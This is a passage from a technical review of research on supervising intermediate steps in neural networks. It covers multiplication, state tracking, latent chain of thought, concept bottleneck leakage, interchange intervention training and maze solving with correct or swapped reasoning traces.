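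It is also unclear whether the step-removal network learned the steps in its traces. Those traces contained partial products like 48 and 360, whereas the values ĉₖ add up digit products by column. Bai and colleagues report no probes for these partial products, so training on the traces may have helped the network find a different method.

### Why the middle digits stall

The answer-only network learned the digits c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost immediately and c₂ somewhat later, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. Once it had learned c₂, all the remaining error came from those four digits. They still produced gradients, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help even though a much better solution exists.

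A likely reason is that, without the auxiliary loss, partial progress on a middle digit barely reduces the loss. If a network adds only three of the four products in a column, the last digit of its sum is still usually wrong. The auxiliary loss measures how far the sum is from ĉₖ, so adding one more correct product usually reduces it. With the auxiliary loss, the network learned the outer digits first and then the inner ones, with c₅ last.

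Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, had seen a similar order when they trained a small transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. The model learned the lowest and highest digits first. The last cases it learned were those where a column both receives a carry and passes one on. They attributed the model's difficulties to handling successive carries and storing intermediate results. They got more than 99.9% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers after several changes, including having the model write the answer from the lowest digit up.

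Answer-only training does not always fail on four-digit factors either. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small got 29% right after training only on answers, perhaps because it was pretrained and had ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues' networks. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, reached much higher accuracy by putting a space between the digits. They trained a six-layer transformer on a million problems, with answers only. Its accuracy was 1% without spaces and 89% with them, and two other random seeds with spaces gave 80% and 78%. They suggest that the space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit, though they have not ruled out other explanations.

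Satariyan and colleagues also ran a kind of intervention that Bai and colleagues did not. They took the hidden state at the space before the digit in a problem with a carry of 5 and copied it into a problem with a carry of 10. If the products in the column add up to 37, a carry of 10 gives 47 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 gives 42 and the digit 2. If the copied state encodes the carry, the digit should therefore change from 7 to 2. They chose pairs of problems with the same column sum wherever possible, which was at least 90% of the time. For one of the middle columns, the digit changed to the predicted value in 46% of cases when they copied the state after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. For the next three columns up, copying the state at this one position had only a partial effect.

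The column sums match, so the test cannot distinguish a state that holds the carry from one that holds ĉₖ. Either way, the network uses an intermediate value that no loss supervised. Step-level supervision is therefore one way to get a transformer to carry, and a better input format can be another.

Wei (2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependency. If the products of binary digits are laid out on a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on factors of two to six binary digits, learned a rule for updating the grid. Applied repeatedly, the rule gave correct answers on all test problems, which had factors of up to 4,096 binary digits.

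Wei credits the match between the grid and the local rule. But the training also provided very dense step-level supervision by giving the network the correct next state of the grid from random intermediate states. Five other architectures trained with the same grid and targets learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to apply their own updates repeatedly to longer numbers. Step-level supervision was therefore not enough without a suitable architecture.

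### Two ways of tracking a rearrangement

The multiplication experiments compare networks that succeed with one that fails. They don't show whether supervision can determine which of two working mechanisms a network learns, as with Networks A and B. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, come closer to testing this. They gave language models sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained them to output the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

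Li and colleagues found that the models learned one of two mechanisms. They found no evidence that any model used the obvious method of updating the order one rearrangement at a time, although the training targets included every intermediate order.

In the associative mechanism, the network combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, then eight, and so on. This works because (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃) has the same effect as applying the four rearrangements in turn. Each layer can double the length of a group, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

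In the parity-associative mechanism, the network first finds the parity of the whole sequence. Any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of a sequence depends only on how many odd rearrangements it contains, so the network can find it in a few early layers without tracking their order. With three objects, parity narrows the six possible orders to three. The network then finds the remaining information by combining groups of rearrangements, as in the associative mechanism.

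Li and colleagues used several tests to tell the mechanisms apart:

- **Patching.** They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, then copied hidden states from one run to the other at different layers and positions. In associative models, the positions that mattered followed the doubling pattern. In parity-associative models, copying states at the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected if the model had already computed parity separately.
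- **Probing.** In parity-associative models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers. In associative models, it could do so only at the last layer or not at all.
- **Longer sequences.** Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the exact order right. Associative models lost both at the same length, and they generally handled longer sequences.
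- **Attention.** Parity-associative models had early heads that attended mainly to odd rearrangements. Associative models had none.

Only the patching test intervenes on hidden states, but the results of all four tests agree. Li and colleagues caution that these results match what each mechanism would produce but do not prove that a model implements it exactly.

### Steering the choice

Without further intervention, the mechanism a model learned depended partly on chance. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different mechanisms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms. Pythia models usually learned the associative mechanism if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they were not.

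Li and colleagues could control which mechanism a model learned by adding a training task. Models trained first to predict only the parity of the sequence, and then on the full task, learned the parity-associative mechanism. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative one. An auxiliary loss that required an early layer, such as the third, to encode parity during training had the same effect. Models usually handled longer sequences better if that layer had to encode the current rearrangement as well as parity.

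This is good evidence that supervising an intermediate value can determine whether a network learns a computation that relies on that value. The main weakness is that Li and colleagues classified the models in their steering experiments early in training, by their accuracy on sequences of different lengths, and did not repeat the patching tests on each model. The supervised value was also unhelpful, since the associative mechanism usually generalizes better.

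Training that gives no information about intermediate values can also influence which mechanism a model learns. Li and colleagues generated documents in which the "words" were rearrangements and word frequencies varied between documents. Models trained from scratch to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative mechanism. Documents of uniformly random words had no such effect, and neither did starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them.

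Later work shows that a model can still rely on parity after long training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, also trained transformers to output the order of four objects after every rearrangement. After five million training updates, one model tracked the exact order reliably for only the first nine rearrangements. From the 17th on, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, and in 8.28% of those cases it also got the exact order right. Four objects have 24 possible orders, 12 of each parity, so a model that tracks only parity should get the order right one time in 12, or 8.3% of the time.

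Zhang and Li suggest that the training signals from different examples cancel out. Each example favours one order over the others with the same parity, but across many examples these preferences nearly average to zero. They tried to correct the gradients, but the model still did not get past its limit, so they do not settle on a cause.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, on records of Python sessions that rearrange five objects. The study found that pretrained transformers need to see the state frequently during training to learn to track it. A transformer trained from scratch failed to learn this even with a curriculum that began by revealing the state after every command. DeltaNet, a recurrent network, learned to track the state in all five runs and still tracked it on longer sequences.

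### Hidden reasoning in language models

Nobody knows in advance which hidden states a good solution to a word problem should contain, so researchers have to derive targets from written solutions. Most of this work uses latent chain of thought, in which a model takes its own hidden state as its next input instead of writing a token. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of supervision for GPT-2 on grade-school word problems.

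| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no hidden steps | 18.7% |
| Answers only, with hidden steps | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps gradually replace written ones | 31.2% |
| The same, with hidden states matched to fixed vectors for the steps | 23.2% |
| The same, with a decoder that must recover the written steps from the hidden states | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

Hidden steps gave no benefit when the model trained only on answers. Most of the gradient reached the first hidden step and little reached the later ones. In the multiplication network, by contrast, the unsolved digits still produced gradients, but the loss stopped falling.

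The form of the target also mattered. Matching each hidden state to the average embedding of a written step lowered accuracy, probably because one fixed vector loses much of the step's content. The decoder allowed any representation from which the step could be recovered. But adding the decoder to answer-only training gave only 18.2% accuracy, so the decoder loss did not help by itself. Chen and colleagues also found that models were more accurate when the steps could be recovered better from their hidden states. This correlation across models does not show that the models used those steps.

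Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether a three-layer transformer uses intermediate values to reach its answer. This student model learned from a teacher that writes out every intermediate value, but it was trained to match the teacher's hidden state only at the point just before the answer. Each round of the task multiplied a running value by the next input, added 1, and kept the remainder after division by 50. With two rounds, the student encoded the intermediate value, and replacing the relevant hidden states with those from a problem with a different intermediate value changed the answer. With four or more rounds, probes could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate values.

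*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.2-1B. Coconut and CODI supervise the hidden steps only indirectly, while CoLaR and *SIM-CoT* (2025) have targets for the steps themselves. CoLaR matches hidden states to compressed versions of the written tokens, and SIM-CoT uses a decoder to recover each written step. When Cui and colleagues removed the hidden steps on word problems, CoLaR's accuracy fell almost to zero, but CODI still reached about 30% on Llama. Adding strong noise to the last hidden step reduced Coconut's accuracy on Llama from about 34% to 20%.

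Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision makes a model rely more on its hidden steps. The comparison only partly supports this, because the methods also differ in other ways. In addition, adding noise to a hidden state tests whether the model depends on that state, but not whether the state encodes a particular value. On a set of logic puzzles, the same noise greatly reduced CoLaR's accuracy but hardly affected SIM-CoT's, even though SIM-CoT's training also included a target for every step.

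## Intermediate variables that are predicted correctly and bypassed

Network B outputs the partial products 48 and 360 but gets 408 from 340 + 68, so it meets a target for the partial products perfectly without using them. How easily a network can do this depends on where the developer puts the target. Let x be the question, c the intermediate variable and y the answer. With a side output, the network computes c on one branch and y on another (x → c and x → y). With a bottleneck, c lies on the only path to the answer (x → c → y). Intervention training leaves the connections as they are, but overwrites c and penalises the network unless y changes to match.

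### Side outputs

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. The training photographs also had labels for 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. A network trained only on species got 17.5% of the test photographs wrong. Adding the concepts as side outputs lowered the error to 16.2%, probably because the two tasks share most of their layers. But if this network mistakes a black wing for a brown one, correcting that output doesn't change the species it predicts.

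Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used written reasoning as the side output. They had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, answer questions and write a rationale for each answer. They then trained much smaller T5 models on two tasks, with a prefix on the input to indicate whether the model should output the answer or the rationale. The loss is

L = L_label + λ L_rationale,

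where each term is the usual cross-entropy on the output tokens. After training, users ask only for the answer. The model writes no rationale first, so its answer cannot depend on a written one.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried putting the rationale before the answer in a single output. The four test sets cover judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI and ANLI), answering common-sense questions (CQA) and solving arithmetic word problems (SVAMP).

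| Training of a T5 model with 220 million parameters | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale as a separate task | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Rationale, then answer, in one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

The model did best when its answer could not depend on a written rationale. When the answer came after the rationale and could use it, accuracy hardly rose on two test sets and fell slightly on the others. Learning to write rationales may still have led the model to compute similar steps in its hidden states. The ablations by Hsieh and colleagues don't test this, because they vary only the training format and the model that wrote the rationales.

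### Hints for classical algorithms

A program can list the correct intermediate states of a classical algorithm, such as insertion sort, for any input. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) covers 30 such algorithms and provides these states as "hints", which for insertion sort include the current order of the list and the positions the algorithm is working on. A network trained on the benchmark updates its hidden states once per step, and the loss adds the errors in its predicted hints to the error in its final output. The network usually receives its predicted hints as input to the next step, so they can affect the answer. But its hidden states also carry over between steps, so it can bypass the hints.

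In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) compared networks with and without hints. They trained the networks on problems with up to 16 elements and tested them on problems with 64. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100, for six of the 18 algorithms.

| Algorithm | Standard hints | No hints | No hints, redesigned network | Hint-ReLIC |
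|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Topological sort | 87.3 | 84.3 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 72.2 |

The plain networks without hints scored higher than the standard hint networks on 12 of the 18 algorithms, and the redesigned networks did so on 14. Some of these differences are within the noise of five training runs. The redesign also changed more than the hints. It kept the extra computation normally used to predict and re-read hints, and for most algorithms it removed the elements' positions from the input.

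Hint-ReLIC, a method by Bevilacqua and colleagues, uses hints differently, training the network to give the same prediction when parts of the input that are irrelevant to the current step change. In bubble sort, for example, each step compares two elements, so changing the rest of the list should not affect the current step. Hint-ReLIC beat the redesigned networks on 14 of the 17 algorithms with results for both. Hints therefore seem to help more when training also restricts what each step may depend on.

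To see why standard hints helped so little, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova examined the network's predictions after every step of insertion sort. The hint predictions approached the final order gradually, roughly as the algorithm does, but the network had trouble relating them to its final output. The researchers suggest that it may treat predicting the hints as a separate task. When trained without hints, the network found almost all of its final answer in the first few steps, working on many elements in parallel.

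Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found a similar shortcut in the benchmark's own network, even though it was trained with hints. They applied the network's output decoder to its hidden states after each step, on 64 lists of 16 numbers. By step 4, the decoder already produced the fully sorted order for half of the lists, whereas insertion sort never finished before step 14. The network's hint accuracy also stayed low, so it mostly ignored the hints. Their training curves cover only 1,000 updates, compared with up to 10,000 for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, and longer training might have improved the hint predictions.

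As a remedy, Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a network that reduces each element's hidden state to one of a few discrete states after every step, so it can't carry a partly computed answer forward. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. But without an extra training target for the state of the algorithm's inner loop, it failed even on lists of 16. Like Wei's multiplication grid, it needed both a suitable architecture and dense step-level supervision.

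Whether hints help also depends on the algorithm. *FloydNet* (2026), which tests a newer architecture, reports that hints improved performance on six tasks, including depth-first search and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but not on most others. The networks with hints had only 8 layers, because predicting hints takes more memory, while those without had 32 to 80, so depth may account for some of the difference.

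### A bottleneck before the answer

Koh and colleagues' main proposal was to put the concepts on the only path to the answer. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept, so that a first network g predicts the concepts from the image and a second network f predicts the species from those concepts alone. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concepts, and receives g's predictions only after training.
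- **Sequential:** g trains first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both train together on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The error on birds was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The jointly trained model predicted arthritis severity slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441.

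This design cannot have a separate branch like Network B's. But the concept units hold more information than whether each concept is present, so a shortcut can still pass through the bottleneck.

### How concept scores leak the answer

Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so a classifier that knows only these two concepts should be unable to tell them apart. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) explain in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* how it still could. Suppose the concept predictor g gives a cat 0.98 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and a dog 0.97 for fur and 0.98 for tail. A person who inspects the scores sees fur and a tail both times, but the label predictor f can identify the animal by comparing the two numbers. Lowering one score from 0.98 to 0.97 adds only 0.01 to the concept loss. If cats and dogs are equally common, telling them apart removes 0.69 from the label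 loss, so joint training favours encoding the animal in the scores.

This is called information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

the uncertainty about the label y given the yes-or-no concepts c, minus the uncertainty that remains when the scores ĉ are also available. In the example, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

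Leakage also occurs when g is trained without the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using images of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every image. They trained g to score these concepts, froze it, and then trained f to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. f reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept values would allow only 50%. A score reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and this distance carries information about the image's general shape.

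In a second experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. If those two concepts have the same value, they determine the label; otherwise, it is equally likely to be positive or negative. A predictor that uses only the true values of the two concepts ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained network did so 99.9% of the time, so it must have passed information about the third concept through the units for the other two.

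Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the parts of the input that a concept's score depended on did not correspond to anything meaningful about that concept.

Havasi and colleagues found that a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01 identified the species in 82.1% of bird photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of them. Getting every concept right is a strict criterion, since a network with an independent 3% chance of error on each concept would also do so only about 3% of the time. Better evidence of leakage comes from their interventions, in which replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the jointly trained networks less accurate, because the correct values erased the extra information in the scores.

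A network can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model and found almost no leakage in one of them, ECBM, because ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

### What it costs to stop the leak

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no before f receives it. With these hard concepts, Havasi and colleagues identified 79.5% of bird species correctly, about three points fewer than with the best leaky network. They recovered most of the loss by having g predict the concepts one at a time, with the earlier ones as input, so that it could learn which concepts occur together. This network identified 81.7% of species correctly and got every concept right on 81.4% of photographs, but it took about five times as long to train as the leaky networks.

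Rounding lowers accuracy much more when important concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, classified species with 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid network that added 500 unlabelled units to the 22 concept units reached 73.3%.

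Other recent remedies penalise the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that being able to predict a concept from a hidden state doesn't limit what else the state contains. Its method therefore also predicts the hidden state from the concept, which discourages the state from varying in ways the concept does not explain. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on information and finds that accuracy then rises steadily as users correct more concepts, while hard bottlenecks start at a much lower accuracy. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a change to the layer that predicts the concepts reduced leakage about the label by 30% while accuracy stayed at about 98%, but substantial leakage remained.

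Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is acceptable if the network still responds properly to corrections. Large hybrid networks often don't, because f can rely on the unlabelled units. The proposed solution adds a loss on the network's answer when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. With this loss, the hybrid network became more accurate as users corrected more concepts. It also came to use the concepts much as the bottleneck with little leakage does. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units for each species, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

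The same loss worked even without concept targets. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with the true concept values during training. The network learned to use these values, and as a result its own activity in the 22 units came to predict the concepts fairly well, with an average ranking accuracy of 81%.

Correcting only some of the intermediate values can still make the answer worse. Suppose a network predicts the partial products of 12 × 34 as 58 and 350 instead of 48 and 360. The two errors cancel, so it correctly answers 408. If a user corrects only the 58, the answer becomes 398. This network uses both values, so a worse answer after a correction is not by itself evidence of a bypass.

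In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even in networks arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. In their experiments, training with a loss computed with all concepts corrected reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They add a second loss that penalizes the network whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Training with both losses greatly reduced the harm and preserved accuracy.

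### Training on swapped values

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training objective. Their method, interchange intervention training, needs a causal model, which is a small program that computes the answer through named steps. For each pair of inputs, a base b and a source s, the researcher swaps the hidden state for one step from the source run into the base run. The causal model undergoes the same swap, and its answer is the target. The loss is

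Σ Loss(causal model's answer to b with step V from s, network's answer to b with hidden state N_V from s),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and N_V is the part of the network assigned to V.

Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the causal model, V₁ is the first input, V₂ is the second, and the answer is true if both are true. The network has two hidden units,

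h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂,

and answers true if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. It is right on all four possible inputs. For (1, 1), for example, the sum is 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05.

Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first unit. The source gives h₁ = 0.45 and the base keeps h₂ = 0.50, so the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and answers false. In the causal model, V₁ is now true and V₂ was already true, so the target is true. One training update on this error raises the weight of 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight of 0.50 to 0.5512, with small changes to the output weights and the constant. The same swap then gives

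1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 ≈ 0.13,

and the network answers true. Before the update, 26 of the 32 possible swaps gave the correct answer, and afterwards all 32 did. The network's answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same.

No ordinary input produces h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.50, so ordinary training never tests this case. Swaps also give Networks A and B different losses, although their ordinary losses are equal. When 58 replaces the stored 48, the target is 418, so Network B's answer of 408 adds to its loss. The gradient can then strengthen a connection from the stored value to the answer, if the architecture has one.

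### Side outputs and swaps compared

Geiger and colleagues compared this method with side outputs on a task with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. For example, a digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right. The test images had some digits in positions where they never appeared in training, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right.

| Training | Correct test answers | Correct test answers after swaps |
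|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Digits as side outputs | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swapping parts of the images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swapping hidden states | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swapping hidden states, with side outputs | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Every network got more than 99% of the training images right. The side outputs did not improve test accuracy on their own, but they helped a little when combined with swaps. Much of the benefit of swaps probably came from new combinations of digits and positions. The successful method could copy the state for a digit from one position to another, and when Geiger and colleagues allowed swaps only within the same position, test accuracy fell to 0.09%. New combinations would also explain why swapping parts of the images worked nearly as well.

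Geiger and colleagues found clearer evidence in a language task that a model can answer correctly without using the intended intermediate step. They trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, with the relation between two of their phrases as the intermediate step. Training on text with swapped phrases led to perfect answers, but when they swapped the network's hidden states, it rarely gave the answer expected if it were using the phrase relation. Training on hidden-state swaps brought both measures close to 100%.

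In a third task, a network had to follow commands to move around a grid. Side outputs were more accurate than swaps on new combinations of colours and shapes (76.9% against 74.1%), but far less accurate with new sizes (39.5% against 65.7%). Using both methods gave the best results in each case.

### What swap training requires

The researcher must know a correct causal model in advance and decide which part of the network should hold each step. Such a model exists for multiplication but not for most questions people ask a language model. The choice of location also affects the results. In the digit task, assigning the steps to layers close to the output did not work, while in BERT the early layers gave worse results than layer 6 and above. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes,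 also notes that different assignments can give different results.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) removes the need for a causal model. Its learner intervenes on parts of a network, observes the effects and learns to predict them. This could help reveal how a network works, but it doesn't train the network to compute its answer through a chosen step.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the swap loss is exactly zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model correctly describes how these interventions affect the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and get imperfect results. *PLOT* (2026) therefore treats a high score as support for the proposed match on the tested pairs, not as proof of an exact match. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the score depends only on the final output, and that a high score is weaker evidence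 of a match when researchers can use very flexible methods to locate a step in the network.

Even a perfect score on the swap loss does not by itself rule out a shortcut. To multiply 12 × 34, a network could compute 340 + 68 = 408, recompute 12 × 4, and add any difference between the stored partial product and the recomputed one. On ordinary inputs the difference is zero, so the answer comes from the shortcut. If the stored 48 is swapped for 58, the network adds 10 and correctly answers 418. The network uses the stored value in the sense that changing it changes the answer, but it would get every ordinary multiplication right without it. Training may seldom produce this design, because it takes more steps than adding 48 and 360.

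## Training on correct and corrupted written traces

A side output affects the answer only if something in the network connects the two. Written steps are always connected to the answer because the model reads them back as input, so it can store a result in its trace and use it later. But writing more tokens also gives the model more computation before it answers, which could help regardless of what the tokens mean. To separate these two benefits, researchers have trained models on traces with wrong or irrelevant content.

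### Memory and extra computation

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. This person might write down results without the calculations behind them, or use a private code. For example, each of the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 can be computed from the ones before it. A program could add 10 to each number when writing it down, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract 10 before using it, and still answer 42. The program would depend on every line it wrote, even though each would look wrong to a reader.

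In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) found that a model uses its written numbers as memory. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply with written steps. Deleting the words from the training traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, had little effect on accuracy. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the trace for 8493 × 7, the model's next result changed from 59,451 to 59,471, which is correct given the new carry.

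There is also evidence that extra computation helps. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved harder problems after producing dots or a "pause" token instead of meaningful steps. The network runs each of these tokens through all its layers, and later tokens can draw on the resulting hidden states. This is closer to extra width than to extra depth, the term Pan and colleagues use, because the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps the network can take unless the model writes a result down and takes it in again at the first layer.

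More text does not by itself improve accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) tested 25 models, comparing shorter and longer solutions that the same model had written for the same question, following the same plan. The extra tokens made almost no difference to the accuracy of independently trained reasoning models. Some other models did gain, but the gain depended on whether the extra text checked the work.

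### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used the architecture of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, which reduced the parameter count to about 380 million. The written steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm.

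A* keeps an open list of cells it has found and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the distance left, which here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It always explores the open cell with the lowest total next. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), a trace might begin

create 1 3 c0 c3, close 1 3 c0 c3, create 1 4 c1 c2.

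"Create" adds a cell to the open list, and "close" moves it to the closed list. The two numbers after the coordinates are the steps taken so far and the estimated distance left.

A checking program replays the trace on its own two lists. It rejects the whole trace if any operation is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that is not a neighbour of the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not open. The trace must also reach the goal, and the path it finds must match the model's final answer. The program does not check whether the search or the path is optimal.

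Each model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces, swapped traces or no traces. A swapped trace is a real A* search of a different maze, but the final path is still correct for the maze in the question. Some models trained on mazes without loops, made with Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on five kinds of maze and, in brackets, the percentage of those paths that had a valid trace. The Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, and the drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves.

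| Test mazes | Wilson training, no traces | Wilson training, correct traces | Wilson training, swapped traces | Random-wall training, correct traces | Random-wall training, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
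| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

On Wilson mazes, training on correct traces raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but training on swapped traces raised it just as much. With random walls, swapped traces led to much higher accuracy than correct ones, and a second training run showed the same pattern (86.8% against 64.9% on random-wall mazes). No random-wall model was trained without traces, so we can't tell from the table how much either kind of trace helped there.

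Because the traces were swapped at random, they contain no information about the maze in the question, so training on them does not teach a model to store such information in the traces it writes. The improvement must come from something else, such as hidden computation while the model writes the trace, or general knowledge of grids learned from predicting the searches. A model trained on filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not include one.

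The swapped-trace models might do better because their answers do not depend on the trace. A correct trace has to fit the maze, and any mistake in it will hurt a model that relies on it. About 31% of the responses from the random-wall model trained on correct traces contained a malformed operation, compared with 4% for the swapped-trace model. If this explanation is right, the lower accuracy of the correct-trace model is evidence that it used its trace.

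Trace validity also fell on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of the correct paths had valid traces. On mazes with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the correct paths had valid traces.

Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. In a set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness. This is plausible, but mixing also leaves fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

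### Rewarding only the path

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding them for a correct path regardless of what the trace contained. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model with correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct paths with valid traces stayed at 97% to 98%. The swapped-trace model improved from 83.3% to 99.5% and still wrote no valid traces.

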